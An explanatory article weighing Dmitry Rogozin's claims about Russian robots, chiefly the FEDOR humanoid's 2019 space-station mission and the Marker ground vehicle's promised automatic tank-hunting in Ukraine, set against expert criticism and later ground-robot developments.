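# Criticism of Dmitry Rogozin's claims about Russian robots

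## What Rogozin said Russian robots could do

Between 2016 and 2023, the Russian politician Dmitry Rogozin said that Russian robots would pilot a spacecraft, learn to make decisions by firing pistols, and find and hit Western tanks in Ukraine. Critics in Russia and abroad replied that the machines could do much less than he said, and some added that he was seeking publicity or spreading propaganda. The dispute is mostly about FEDOR, a humanoid robot, and Marker, an experimental ground vehicle that weighs about three tons and can carry weapons.

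Rogozin spoke about robots from several positions. As deputy prime minister for the defence and space industry from December 2011 to May 2018, he led the creation of the Advanced Research Foundation, a state body for high-risk military research that Western writers often compare to the US agency DARPA. The Foundation later co-developed FEDOR and Marker. From May 2018 to July 2022 he ran Roscosmos, the state space corporation, which flew FEDOR to the International Space Station in August 2019. After losing that job, he led the "Tsar's Wolves" in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine. *Russia's robot tanklet is being pitched as an anti-armor tool*, in Popular Science, described them as a volunteer group trying to improve the technology of Russian forces. Rogozin held no government post when he made his statements about Marker in early 2023. That September he became a senator for the Russian-occupied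 Zaporizhzhia region.

Rogozin made his general case for robots to students and young scientists in the Siberian city of Tomsk on 28 October 2016. According to TASS's *Russia stakes on intelligent weapons* (2016), he argued that Russia had been rearming with Soviet-era designs that had little room left for improvement. He said the war in Syria had shown that the future belonged to robotics and uncrewed aircraft, and that Russia had too few people to defend so much territory. "We are moving towards intelligent weapons because we need them," he said, though at the same meeting he warned against leaving nuclear retaliation to a machine. These arguments concern Russia's needs, while understanding his claims about what particular robots could do requires knowing who or what was controlling them.

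### Teleoperation, supervisory control and autonomy

Suppose a wrench is lying on a workbench and somebody wants the robot to pick it up.

In teleoperation, a person does a job through a robot from a distance. The operator sees through the robot's cameras, and the robot's arm and hand copy the operator's movements. FEDOR's operator wears a special suit for this, according to IBTimes UK's *Terrifying robot trained to shoot using both hands is 'not a Terminator'*. The robot supplies the motors and joints, but if the job requires a wrench, the operator has to find it, choose the angle of approach and notice when it starts to slip.

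In supervisory control, the person sets the task and the robot works out the movements. For example, the operator says "pick up the wrench" or clicks on it on a screen. Software then has to locate the wrench in the camera image, plan a path for the arm that avoids everything else on the bench, and close the fingers hard enough to hold it. The person watches and gives the next instruction. This helps in space, where signals take time to travel and an operator steering every movement is always reacting to an old picture. Far Eastern Federal University (2017) announced tests of one such method, in which the operator replaces real-time commands with small programs that a distant robot runs by itself.

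Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task by its own sensing and software, without step-by-step human control. An autonomous robot with orders to fix a leaking pipe would have to work out that it needs a wrench, find one, pick it up, and try again if it dropped it. Autonomy comes in degrees. Supervisory control already requires a little of it, for the grasp itself, and a robot that waits for a spoken order before each task sits at that end of the scale. (IBTimes UK wrote that FEDOR could work "autonomously" in response to voice commands, which is a generous use of the word.)

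The absence of an operator also doesn't prove much. A robot replaying a recorded movement can pick up a wrench with nobody at the controls, but it will fail if the wrench is moved ten centimetres. Russian military writers distinguish such robots from ones that can adapt. *Russian Robotics* (Thomas, 2021), a survey for the US Army, cites a 2019 Russian article that separates "programmed" machines, which follow a fixed program, from "adaptive" machines, which adjust to changing conditions, and "intelligent" ones, which organise their own actions in combat.

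Calling a machine a "robot" does not specify how it is controlled. Thomas reports that in 2015 Igor Denisov, the Advanced Research Foundation's deputy general director, used the word for both remote-controlled platforms and systems that make decisions automatically. In a short film clip, a hand closing around a wrench looks much the same whether a person, a recording or the robot's own software is moving it.

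### FEDOR as pilot and marksman

FEDOR began as a rescue robot. Russia's Emergencies Ministry ordered it, and work started in 2014 under a project called Rescuer. The Advanced Research Foundation developed it with Android Technics, a private engineering company from the Urals that later co-developed Marker. A new state robotics centre, which President Vladimir Putin established by decree in December 2015, took over coordination. By October 2016 the robot, earlier called Avatar, had been renamed FEDOR, which is a Russian man's name and here stands for the English phrase "Final Experimental Demonstration Object Research".

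According to IBTimes UK, the robot stood about six feet tall, weighed 233 pounds (106 kilograms) and could lift 44 pounds (20 kilograms). By the spring of 2017 its developers had taught it to walk upright, do push-ups, use a drill, screw in a light bulb, put a key in a lock, open a door and drive a car. Most of these are skills a rescuer might need in a building too dangerous to enter, and the idea of having the robot fly a spacecraft came later.

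On 24 October 2016, officials met at the Vostochny cosmodrome in the Russian Far East to discuss its construction. Igor Komarov, then the head of Roscosmos, told them that a new spacecraft called Federation would make its first flight in 2021 with no people aboard, and TASS reported that it would carry "Android equipment". Rogozin said more specifically that androids would pilot it. According to The Moscow Times in *Rogozin* (2016), neither man seems to have elaborated beyond Komarov's remark that "This is one of the ideas."

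This was a plan for a flight five years away, and perhaps not yet a firm one. It became firmer at the end of March 2017, when Yevgeny Mikrin, the Roscosmos designer in charge of crewed spacecraft, said that "all relevant decisions have already been made" and that FEDOR would be the first pilot, according to Space Daily's *Robot Fedor to Guide Russia's Federation Spacecraft in Maiden Flight* (2017).

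The meaning of "pilot" is less clear. The Moscow Times pointed out that Russian engineers design all their crewed spacecraft to fly without input from the cosmonauts. An android in the pilot's seat might therefore work the controls, or it might sit there while the ship flew itself. Two weeks after Mikrin spoke, a TASS report, carried by Army Recognition as *Russia continues test of advanced FEDOR robotic system* (2017), described FEDOR as the spacecraft's "sole passenger".

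On 13 April 2017, Rogozin wrote on Twitter, in Russian, that FEDOR had shown it could shoot with both hands. On 14 April he followed this with posts in English, photographs and a video captioned "Russian fighting robots – guys with iron nature". According to Furness in *Russia's deputy prime minister insists gun-toting robot is not a Terminator*, the video opens with an armed ground vehicle destroying targets with a machine gun and explosives. FEDOR then appears, firing a pistol from each hand at a row of targets.

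In one of the English tweets that BGR reproduced in *Stay Calm, Citizens*, Rogozin wrote that shooting was "a method of teaching the robot to set priorities and make instant decisions". He added, "We are creating AI, not Terminator". In a longer Russian post, which The New Daily translated in *Russia has built a combat robot that shoots with both hands* (2017), he called combat robotics the key to making intelligent machines, with uses in aviation and space. He said the resulting artificial intelligence would have "great practical significance in various spheres".

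These posts describe a shooting test that had already taken place and been filmed. Rogozin wrote that the robot's fine motor skills and decision-making algorithms were "still being improved". He also predicted practical significance, but gave no date.

Rogozin did not mention in either of the English tweets how the robot was aiming. If an operator in the suit was pointing the pistols, the exercise tested whether FEDOR's arms and hands could hold a gun steady and pull a trigger. If the robot's software was choosing among the targets, the exercise tested something close to what he described, since setting priorities means ranking what is in view and acting on that order.

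By the summer of 2019, with FEDOR about to leave for the space station, Rogozin described a more modest role for the robot. He showed Putin pictures of it and told him it would be "an assistant to the crew", the German broadcaster DW reported. Helping to "conquer deep space" would come later. On the station, FEDOR would learn to use simple tools in weightlessness, "from a spanner to a fire extinguisher". The plan was presented as teleoperation, with the cosmonaut Alexander Skvortsov controlling the robot through an exoskeleton and a virtual-reality headset.

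### Marker as tank hunter

Marker dates from about 2019. The Advanced Research Foundation's robotics centre and Android Technics built it as a test vehicle for computer vision, navigation, communications, autonomous driving and the control of several robots as a group. According to Popular Science, the developers assumed that other companies would later turn the results into weapons and tools. Only five Markers existed, according to *Russia says it will fast-track testing of tank-killing robot in Ukraine* (Hauptman, 2023).

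Marker was originally meant to work in combat alongside an infantryman and take its targets from his rifle sight. The turret would turn to wherever he was aiming and fire once he had confirmed the target. Army Recognition's *Russia will use Marker combat UGVs to burn Ukrainian Leopard 2* adds that an operator could also control it remotely, and that it could act autonomously if programmed to do so. The Foundation expected combat robots to do more and more by themselves, with "a gradual reduction in the role of the operator".

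While at Roscosmos, Rogozin announced that a Marker had begun patrolling Vostochny in remote-controlled and autonomous modes. On 15 January 2023, by then with the Tsar's Wolves, he wrote on Telegram that Marker would soon have its "baptism of fire in Donbas", according to The Debrief's article *Russia Wants To Use Robotic Tanks To Combat Advanced Western Armor*. He said it "functions autonomously" and could locate targets up to 15 kilometres away.

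In the Modern War Institute's *Bureaucrat's Gambit*, Samuel Bendett, an analyst of Russian military technology at the American research organisation CNA, set out Rogozin's explanations of Marker's range and autonomy. The range came from a drone on a power cable, which Marker would send to a height of 150 metres, giving the drone's cameras a line of sight of 15 to 20 kilometres. The autonomy was limited to driving, in which an operator would indicate a destination and Marker would choose its own route, as several of the vehicles had done in a forest trial in 2021. This is supervisory control, with a good deal of autonomy between instructions.

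Rogozin went further eleven days later, on 26 January, just after the United States and Germany had agreed to send Ukraine their main battle tanks, the Abrams and the Leopard 2. He told the state news agency RIA Novosti that the combat version of Marker had an electronic catalogue of targets in its control system, with visible-light and infrared images. He said the robot could identify enemy equipment automatically by comparing what its cameras saw with the catalogue. Once deliveries of the tanks began, Marker would receive their images too, and would then be able to "detect and hit American and German tanks with ATGMs automatically" (ATGMs are anti-tank guided missiles). On Telegram he wrote that everyone agreed the strike version should be ready for the tanks' "destruction along with the crews" by the time they arrived.

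According to Army Recognition, Rogozin also told the media that Marker's weapon mount could swivel through 540 degrees in a second. He said the robot would pick the most significant target by itself and choose suitable firepower to hit it. FEDOR's pistol practice in 2017 had been meant to teach it to set priorities and decide quickly, and Rogozin was now promising those abilities in a robot that was going to war.

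On 2 February he announced that four Markers had reached the Donbas "strictly on schedule". He said his team was starting to load the target images, test the algorithms for fighting as a group and install anti-tank weapons, according to TASS's *Four Russian combat robots arrive in Donbass, says ex-space chief*. The vehicles were to go to a training ground before going into combat.

Rogozin reported only the delivery as done in the Donbas. He claimed that Marker already had the catalogue, while the trials were still planned. He predicted that Marker would hit an Abrams or a Leopard, but by his own account this depended on images and missiles that his team had only begun to install.

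He also did not explain what "automatically" meant for the decision to fire. With a human in the loop, Marker might drive itself and find a tank, but a person would have to approve each strike. With a human on the loop, Marker would select its targets while a person supervised and could overrule it. Bendett wrote in his Modern War Institute article that it was unclear which of these the experiment would use, or whether an operator would drive the vehicle by remote control. Rogozin's wording suggests supervision at least as loose as having a human on the loop. That would have been a large step for the Russian army. According to Thomas, Russian military analysts were still writing in 2019 that only a human, working by remote control, had the authority to open fire.

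## Whether FEDOR could do what was claimed

A sceptic can accept that every video of FEDOR is genuine and still doubt what Rogozin said about it. On this view, FEDOR mainly repeated a person's movements, so the videos of it shooting and driving are evidence of good motors and joints, not of an ability to make decisions.

Much of the support for this argument comes from the robot's developer, Android Technics. Yevgeny Dudorov, who ran the company in 2019, described the controls in *FEDOR*, an article in the Russian defence magazine *The New Defence Order. Strategy*. He said an operator could use a laptop or a joystick, but neither was precise enough for delicate work, so the company preferred a suit, a rigid exoskeleton with sensors, motors and a head-mounted display. On the space station, FEDOR worked in copying mode, which Dudorov called "avatar mode". He said this was for safety.

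### How copying mode works

Suppose the operator wants FEDOR to push a plug into a socket.

1. The operator reaches forward, and sensors in the suit measure how far each of its joints has turned.
2. The suit sends these measurements to a laptop through a USB cable.
3. A program on the laptop converts them into commands for the robot's joints and sends the commands on through a network cable.
4. The robot's motors move its arm and hand to match the operator's.
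5. The robot's cameras send a picture back to the operator's display. The operator sees that the plug is a centimetre too far to the left, moves a hand, and the cycle begins again.

The motors in suits of this kind can also push back against the operator's arm, so the operator feels some of the resistance the robot meets. The program on the laptop can work without any information about what a plug is or where the socket is, because the operator supplies all of that.

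Copying mode is harder for the operator than it sounds. In February 2019 the Cosmonaut Training Center tested it with test cosmonauts and instructors who volunteered, using a mock-up robot called TM-1 rather than FEDOR. *Some Results of Experimentation with the Anthropomorphic Robotic System* (Sorokin, Kud-Sverchkov and Chebotaryov, 2019) describes the trials; Kud-Sverchkov is a test cosmonaut. The team had listed eight operations that cosmonauts perform, including joining electrical connectors and undoing threaded fasteners. Because of the mock-up's technical limits, they tested only three: clipping a carabiner to a handrail and releasing it, pressing a button, and flipping a switch.

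Every operator made minor errors in training. They coordinated their movements poorly without virtual-reality goggles and misjudged distances with the goggles on. They improved with practice and worked much faster in the graded trials. Afterwards they rated the robot's handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which test pilots use to rate aircraft from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Half gave it a 5, which the researchers interpreted as adequate, and one in eight gave it a 10, for unacceptable defects. The centre then used these results to train Alexander Skvortsov, who would operate FEDOR in orbit. The centre's focus on operators makes sense because most of the skill in copying mode is theirs.

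FEDOR may also have had some autonomy. The space magazine ROOM reported in *Roscosmos to send Humanoid AI robot to ISS this week* (2019) that the robot could perform "a limited set of actions autonomously" as well as copy an operator. That phrase could cover anything from replaying a recorded gesture to finding an object by camera.

### What a video would have to show

A video could be good evidence of autonomy if it showed enough. To check Rogozin's claim that FEDOR was learning to set priorities, a viewer would want to see:

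- the whole exercise in one unbroken shot, with the control suit in view and nobody wearing it;
- someone from outside the team moving the targets once the robot is ready, so that a recorded movement would miss;
- targets of different importance, including some that the robot should leave alone, so that the order of its shots reveals a ranking;
- a surprise, such as a target falling over, which the robot handles without help;
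- the number of attempts, including the failures.

Somebody could still be steering with a joystick out of shot, so engineers would want the control logs too.

The 2017 clip doesn't settle whether FEDOR could rank targets. Its row of targets is close to the easiest case for a robot replaying recorded movements or controlled by a human operator, and would give a robot that could rank targets very little chance to show it.

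### The flight to the International Space Station

The 2019 flight was a better test, because FEDOR had set tasks and other people were watching. It left the Baikonur cosmodrome on 22 August in the pilot's seat of the uncrewed Soyuz MS-14. According to DW, it held a small Russian flag and read out the rocket's telemetry on the way up. A caption in DW's *Russian robot Fedor's capsule fails to dock* (2019) describes it as "not steering", and the Soyuz was meant to dock automatically.

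On 24 August the docking failed for reasons unrelated to FEDOR. The spacecraft was within 60 metres of the station when controllers called off the attempt, according to TASS's *Russia's android Fedor to complete ISS program*. They suspected a signal amplifier on the station's side of Kurs, the automatic rendezvous system. DW reported that NASA also blamed the rendezvous system and not the Soyuz.

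The failure is relevant to the idea of a robot pilot, though. On a crewed Soyuz, a cosmonaut can take over from the automatic system and dock by hand. With FEDOR in the seat, the ship backed away and people had to solve the problem. NASASpaceflight (2019) reported that crew members on the station boarded another Soyuz and flew it manually to a different port. MS-14 docked at the vacated port early on 27 August, Moscow time.

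Rogozin claimed in 2016 that androids would pilot a different ship, the Federation, so this flight didn't strictly refute him. But three years later, FEDOR sat in the pilot's seat as a passenger that could read out data.

On the station, Skvortsov wore the suit while fellow cosmonaut Alexei Ovchinin watched over the robot. On 30 August, under Skvortsov's control, FEDOR joined plug connectors to imitate a cable repair on the station's exterior, according to TASS's *Russian humanoid robot completes simulation of spacewalk operations*. It also used a drill and a towel, according to Interfax's *Robot FEDOR returns to Korolyov* (2019), and landed in Kazakhstan on 7 September. AFP's *Russia terminates robot Fedor after space odyssey* (2019) describes a video in which FEDOR holds the drill shakily until Ovchinin takes it away. When the defence magazine asked Dudorov for the most sophisticated job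 FEDOR had to do aboard, he named getting the robot from the Soyuz into the station and back, which was largely the cosmonauts' work.

Reports also described two incidents in which FEDOR wouldn't switch on, one in orbit and one after landing. AFP, citing the Russian state agency RIA Novosti, reported that Ovchinin complained to mission control from orbit that it took more than a dozen attempts to start the robot. "Maybe I should bash it with a hammer," he said. It did eventually start, since it went on to do its tasks. After the landing, the team couldn't turn it on. Dudorov's explanation, which doesn't cover the trouble in orbit, was that the battery had probably run down. He told TASS this on 17 September and said engineers had since found no mechanical or electrical faults.

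### Why FEDOR did not fly again

Around the time of the flight, Rogozin said FEDOR's next step might be more tests on the Federation or a spacewalk. "That's what he's being created for. We don't really need him inside the station," he told Interfax, according to The Express Tribune.

On 11 September, four days after the landing, Dudorov conceded that FEDOR could not replace people on spacewalks. "There's nothing more for him to do there," he told RIA Novosti. Its long legs were no use outside the station. According to Roscosmos, the legs stayed locked throughout the trip, and FEDOR had no programming for gripping the station's handrails. The missing programming is at least as serious a problem as the legs, because cosmonauts move around outside by pulling themselves along the rails, and a robot that can't do this can't get to its work.

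The developers had started with a rescue robot. Dudorov told *The New Defence Order. Strategy* that they offered the technology to Roscosmos and the nuclear corporation Rosatom after the Emergencies Ministry proved unready to use it, and that they had to improve the robot significantly to meet even the minimum standards for research equipment in orbit.

The official account of the mission is very different. Igor Sokhin, the director of space robotics at Android Technics, said that FEDOR had accomplished all its tasks, in six sessions on the station and one "beyond", according to Interfax's *FEDOR robot's scientific program completed*. He was slightly more cautious in TASS's *Nearly all experiments involving Russia's Fedor robot were completed*, calling the experiment "almost 100% complete". In 2026 Interfax still reported that FEDOR had completed its entire planned programme.

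Both accounts can be true, because the programme was small. Dudorov had told TASS after the failed docking that the whole programme would take two days. It mostly tested fine motor skills inside the station, with a cosmonaut in control. Sokhin's main finding was that weightlessness did not make the robot far harder, or impossible, to control, as some had feared. This was worth finding out, since a floating robot that pushes on a plug also pushes itself backwards. But passing these tests would not show that FEDOR could work outside the station.

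NASA's own humanoid robot, Robonaut 2, never went on a spacewalk either. It was on the station from 2011 to 2018 and worked well with switches, knobs and tools when astronauts operated it remotely, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Robot Just Might Be an Astronaut's Best Friend*. FEDOR's failure to get outside was therefore not an embarrassment unique to Russia, although Robonaut 2 had seven years aboard and FEDOR had less than two weeks.

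Few named Russian cosmonauts, engineers or space writers seem to have judged FEDOR itself in public. The space expert Igor Marinin called it "the very first step" and expected more advanced robots to follow, which is at most mild criticism. The retired cosmonauts Maxim Surayev and Alexander Samokutyayev had criticised Russia's space programme for falling behind the American one, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Humanoid Space Robot Taken Off Twitter After Cosmonaut Spat* (2020). Their criticism does not appear to have been about FEDOR, although the robot's Twitter account insulted them in 2020.

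The most damaging expert judgement comes from Dudorov, whose company built the robot. He was already outlining a replacement, which gave him some reason to stress the old model's limits. But the problem with the legs is plain from the design, and Roscosmos itself acknowledged the problem with the handrails.

### Teledroid

Within days of the landing, Rogozin said that the next robot would have no legs and would look less human. That robot, Teledroid, also from Android Technics, took seven years to reach orbit. It launched on the cargo ship Progress MS-36 on 24 November 2026 and arrived at the station two days later, as RIA Novosti reported in *Cargo Ship Progress MS-36 Docks with the ISS* (2026). Kommersant's *Russian Humanoid Robot Teledroid Leaves for the ISS* (2026) describes it as a torso with two arms that can use a hammer, a ratchet wrench and a carabiner. An exoskeleton and an operator's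 workstation had gone up in September so that a cosmonaut inside the station can control the arms.

Yury Chebotaryov, a senior researcher at the Cosmonaut Training Center, listed three control modes in Interfax's *Russian cosmonauts begin spacewalk training with robot assistant* (2026). Copying mode works much as it did for FEDOR. In supervisory mode, the cosmonaut gives the robot tasks by voice. The third mode is automatic, and Chebotaryov gave no example of it.

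The programme has about 40 sessions. Dudorov says in Vesti.ru's *Teledroid's Designer Describes Plans for Using the Robot in Space* (2026) that up to 20 will take place in a virtual simulator and up to 20 with the robot itself, first inside the station and then outside. Lenta.ru's *Details Emerge of Teledroid's Work on the ISS* (2026) reported that Dmitry Bakanov, the current head of Roscosmos, expects work to begin in the first quarter of 2027. As of early December 2026, Teledroid has reached the station but has not yet demonstrated its abilities there.

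Teledroid's design already supports part of the criticism of FEDOR, because it has no legs. The design avoids the handrail problem without solving it. Although Teledroid is supposed to spare people spacewalks, the cosmonauts Pyotr Dubrov and Anna Kikina are due to make one to mount it on the station's Nauka module. Alexei Bogdanov, chief designer at Android Technics, says it will stay fixed to the hull at first, according to Govorit Moskva's *Teledroid Will Free the ISS Crew from Dangerous Work in Open Space*. In a fixed position it won't need to climb, but it can only work on what is within reach.

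Bogdanov also says the crew will control Teledroid from inside by having it copy their movements. The sceptics' description of FEDOR as a machine that repeats an operator's movements will therefore also apply to its successor, at least at first.

The engineers can also claim some vindication. They adapted a rescue robot for space, flew it, learned that a person could control it in weightlessness, and dropped the legs from the design. This is a fairly normal way to develop a machine, though a cheaper experiment might have shown that legs were a bad idea. The critics were right that FEDOR was no replacement for a spacewalking cosmonaut. Whether the programme can produce such a replacement depends on how Teledroid performs outside the station.

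Copying mode is still a reasonable way to control either robot. Repairs outside a space station are rare and varied, so there are few chances to train software on them, and errors can have serious consequences. This makes a trained cosmonaut's judgement valuable. The operator is also close by, so the signals arrive almost at once. In Tyulyubaeva's *Teledroid Robot Sent to the ISS Will Help Reduce Risks for Cosmonauts* (2026), Kikina described the aim as having a machine take the person's place outside while a person still controls it from somewhere comfortable.

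The main drawback of copying mode is that the operator can't do much else while wearing the suit. Bogdanov says that Teledroid's chief purpose is to free up the crew, but Chebotaryov calls copying the most labour-intensive mode for cosmonauts. It can take people out of danger and may save them the long preparation for a spacewalk, but it won't free many hours because the robot needs its operator for every movement. The voice-commanded and automatic modes have to work if the robot is to save the crew much time.

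Distance also weakens the case for copying, since a radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to travel to the Moon and back. Rogozin himself said in September 2019 that robots on the Moon would need artificial intelligence because of this delay, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Humanoid Robot Says It Wants to Build Robot Colonies In Space*.

Teleoperation becomes a fault when someone presents it as autonomy. The 2019 mission largely avoided this, since Russian news agencies reported that Skvortsov was controlling the robot. FEDOR's work in orbit could not show that it made its own decisions, because Skvortsov was making them. Rogozin's 2017 posts about the shooting are harder to defend, because he left out who or what was aiming the pistols.

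## Whether Marker and other combat robots matched the claims

Marker had a better claim to autonomy than FEDOR, since several of the vehicles had driven themselves through a forest in 2021. But this doesn't show that Marker could find a tank, and there is much less public evidence for its abilities other than driving.

Marker's developers had tried it in coastal areas in 2019, according to Janes, and tested voice commands, according to Samuel Bendett's Modern War Institute article. They also had it guard the Vostochny cosmodrome and shoot at small drones. To hit a Leopard tank automatically, as Rogozin promised, Marker would have to complete five steps.

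1. It has to detect that something is there, perhaps under trees or behind a wall. The drone tests are the nearest evidence. Yevgeny Dudorov of Android Technics said that Marker detected flying drones automatically and hit them at short range, according to Unmanned Airspace. A radar helped it do this, and a drone in the sky is easier to pick out than a tank in a wood.
2. It has to classify the object as a Leopard and not a lorry, a Russian tank or a wreck. Janes lists equipment for identifying targets among Marker's systems. But Rogozin's team was only starting to load the target images on 2 February, so it can hardly have tested Marker on Western tanks by then.
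3. It has to tell enemy from friend. The developer's representatives told German media that Marker recognised friendly troops by their camouflage and insignia, according to EurAsian Times' *Russia Unleashes 'Leopard Hunter' UGVs*. Leopards and Abrams made this step easier than usual, because only Ukraine was due to receive them. Older tanks would be harder, since both armies used Soviet designs.
4. It has to decide to fire, or ask a person. Dudorov's account of the drone tests suggests that Marker could fire by itself, but a mistake about a vehicle on the ground could kill Russian soldiers.
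5. It has to survive long enough to do all this. No public test involved an enemy trying to destroy it.

The steps depend on one another, so errors accumulate. If Marker got each step right 90% of the time (an invented and fairly generous figure), it would complete all five steps only 59% of the time.

Bendett told Hauptman that Marker might have gone through classified tests, so the lack of public evidence doesn't prove that the robot would have failed. Still, without such evidence, outsiders had little reason to believe Rogozin.

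### Bendett's objections

Most of Bendett's technical objections would apply even if Marker's software recognised tanks perfectly. He told Newsweek that the Western tanks were "not going to be operating on their own" (Cook, *Can Russia's Combat Robots Compete with U.S. Abrams Tanks?*, 2023). They would move with infantry, and drones overhead would look for Russian targets, including Marker, so a one-on-one fight between a robot and a tank was unlikely.

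The front was also under almost constant observation. In his Modern War Institute article, Bendett argued that Ukrainian drones would make a combat test very hard to run safely unless the Russians held it far behind the lines. A test there would reveal little about whether a three-ton vehicle could survive at the front.

Bendett also asked what would happen to a damaged Marker. He told Hauptman that Russian military academics had never discussed this, and that sending soldiers to recover the robot would defeat the purpose of using one. The Russians could abandon it, and 19FortyFive's *Russia Has Unmanned 'Armor' That Can Fire Missiles At Tanks* reports Bendett saying that such machines are meant to be expendable. But only five Markers exist, which makes it difficult to treat them that way.

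Bendett couldn't tell how much control a person would have over Marker, but he told Popular Science that remote control was likely, to avoid losses. Remote control would have made the plan more realistic in one respect, since a person can recognise a Leopard on a screen. But Marker would have depended on a control link that Ukraine could try to jam, and it would not have been the automatic tank hunter that Rogozin described.

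There were also too few Markers to counter the Western tank deliveries, though testing them in Ukraine might be a useful experiment. Sources disagree about how many of the five went to the Donbas. Rogozin announced the arrival of the "first four" in a post whose video showed two coming off trucks, while Bendett told The Debrief that three would be tested in Ukraine. Hauptman counted 31 Abrams, 14 British Challenger 2s and about 80 Leopard 2s, or roughly 125 promised tanks. A Marker in one of Rogozin's later videos carried four missiles, so four such vehicles could fire 16 before reloading. If every missile destroyed a tank, more than 100 tanks would remain.

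Building many more Markers would have required a supply of parts. Dudorov said that Russia produced 95% of the electronic components needed for advanced robots, according to The Debrief. Bendett called this "optimistic" and pointed out that almost 80% of FEDOR had consisted of imported parts. The figures don't directly contradict each other, because Dudorov was describing electronics for robotic systems in general and Bendett was describing one older robot. Neither gave a breakdown for Marker.

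### The case for a scout

Bendett was much less sceptical about the version of Marker that carries a drone on a cable. He wrote that the reconnaissance test was the most sensible of Rogozin's plans, because the Russian army had long complained that it couldn't see well enough 10 to 20 kilometres ahead. Marker could stay behind a wall while its drone looked over the top. The cable would allow long flights and replace a radio link, which an enemy could jam.

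The drone flies high enough to have a line of sight of 15 to 20 kilometres, as Rogozin claimed. On a smooth Earth, the distance to the horizon is roughly √(2Rh), where R is the Earth's radius (6,371,000 metres) and h is the camera's height. At the drone's height of 150 metres, the horizon is about 44 kilometres away, more than twice the distance Rogozin claimed.

On real ground, trees can block the drone's view of a tank. At 20 kilometres, its line of sight to the top of the tank passes only about 8 metres above level ground one kilometre in front of the tank, so a row of ten-metre trees there would hide it. The camera must also capture enough detail to identify the tank at that distance. The Kornet, the anti-tank missile that Marker later carried, has a daytime range of 5.5 kilometres, according to TASS. Marker would have to pass the locations of more distant targets to artillery or some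 other weapon, as scouts normally do.

The Russian military expert Viktor Murakhovsky offered some support for the tank-hunting version. He told RIA Novosti that Ukraine's terrain would force NATO tanks to fight at less than 1,500 metres, while their armour was designed for ranges above 2,000 metres, according to The Defense Post's *Russia Readying Tank-Killing Robots for Donbas, Claims Former Space Chief*. If he was right, a missile would be more likely to penetrate the armour and Marker would recognise its target more easily, but Marker would also be well within reach of the tank's gun. His remarks concerned the tanks' weaknesses and do not establish whether Marker could exploit them.

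Bendett thought Marker might work as a dug-in gun platform that fired its missiles when a target came within range. This would be a more modest weapon than a robot that searches for tanks, though it could still be dangerous to them.

### The Uran-9 in Syria

The Russian military had already tested another combat robot, the tank-like Uran-9, during the war in Syria in 2018. The Uran-9 carries a 30 mm cannon and anti-tank missiles. In April 2018, A. P. Anisimov, a senior researcher at a Defence Ministry institute, described the test results at a conference in St Petersburg.

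Russia's unmanned mini-tank performed poorly in combat trials in Syria. According to the American Foreign Policy Council, its operators were supposed to control it from several kilometres away. Among low-rise buildings, they managed an average of 300 to 500 metres. They lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half, according to Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia's unmanned mini-tank*. The sensors could identify targets no more than two kilometres away, and the robot had to stop before it could shoot. A translation of the findings on the blog btvtinfo (2019) also lists eight faults in the circuits for launching anti-tank missiles. Anisimov concluded that Russian combat robots could not yet carry out their tasks in conventional combat.

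Marker was a newer design from another project, so it may not have had the same faults. But the Uran-9 shows how little a controlled demonstration can reveal. The ministry later bought some of the vehicles, and one reportedly destroyed "enemy" units three to five kilometres away at the Zapad exercise in 2021. Bendett (2024), in *Russian UGV developments influenced by Ukraine War*, calls this a scripted drill. He also cites a Russian article from the same year arguing that artillery would annihilate such robots in a battle between large armoured forces.

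When Rogozin made his claim about Marker, one of the Russian military's own researchers had already listed the failures of its best-known attempt to use a ground robot in combat. Marker's public tests had not included the conditions that caused those failures.

### What became of Marker

In late March 2023, Rogozin told TASS that the Kornet-armed Marker would go into serial production once its proving-ground tests were over. He also posted a video of a Marker firing one of the missiles at a mock bunker. According to 19FortyFive, Bendett noted that the vehicle was standing still in an open field during the test. The video is decent evidence that Marker could carry and launch the missile, but not that it could find a target or hit a moving one, because the bunker was stationary and the engineers knew its location. On 16 May, Dudorov said that his company was still fine-tuning the weapons.

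Better evidence for the targeting software came that August, six months after Rogozin's promise. Dudorov said that Marker had used automatic target recognition in a rifle-squad exercise and hit its targets faster and more accurately than a human shooter, according to www1.ru (2023). This is a real achievement if accurate, but the claim came from the manufacturer, and the exercise involved small arms and a grenade launcher on a course without an enemy.

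After that, little was published about Marker in Ukraine. Bendett wrote in 2024 that neither state media nor the pro-Russian Telegram channels that had advertised its arrival ever showed a follow-up to the Donbas tests. By May of that year, he could find no further news of Marker in the Russian media that reported daily on the war. He suggested that the Russians might have planned the tests before small attack drones became so common, and that any tests they held were probably secret and well controlled.

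One dissenting report, Army Recognition's *Russian Army Deploys Marker Drones for the First Time in Ukraine*, cited a Polish research centre in placing Markers with grenade launchers in an attack near the village of Berdychi in 2024. The vehicles may well have been Kur'yers, much smaller Russian robots. Bendett describes footage from 29 March 2024 in which several Kur'yers storm Ukrainian positions before drones destroy them. Even if Army Recognition identified the model correctly, its report describes no fight with a tank.

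Serial production had not begun by January 2025. www1.ru (2025) reported that Russia was preparing to build an improved Marker with Kornet missiles, but the report relied on one commentator, Evgeny Damantsev, who cited an unnamed source. By December 2026 there was no confirmed report of a Marker engaging any tank.

In *The Emerging Role of UGVs*, Tarasov (2026) found no evidence that anyone had deployed large or medium armed ground robots in a recent war. He lists Marker as a reconnaissance robot and includes it among the medium-sized vehicles that developers are considering for evacuating the wounded.

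### Ground robots in 2026

Smaller robots did arrive in large numbers. The Kur'yer carries up to 200 kilograms, and its operator can control it from three to ten kilometres away, according to Defence Blog's *New report tracks Russia's growing combat ground robot fleet*. Its basic version cost about a million roubles ($11,000) in 2024, while the Platforma-M, a combat robot from before the invasion, reportedly cost six million, according to Bendett. An army can afford to lose a Kur'yer, so recovering the wreck matters less.

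Both sides use such machines mostly to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and lay mines, and sometimes to fight. The New York Times reported in July 2026 that robots had assaulted and captured some trenches, according to Koshelenko's summary in *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* (2026).

Many of the figures come from people with a side in the war:

- Mingaliev, in the Russian government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* (2026), says that Russian robots perform up to 90% of supply tasks on some sectors of the front.
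- Viktor Pavlov, an officer in a Ukrainian ground-robot battalion, says that robots meet up to 80% of the infantry's needs in his army corps and carry out 90% of its evacuations of the seriously wounded. He gave these figures in a column for RBC-Ukraine (2026).
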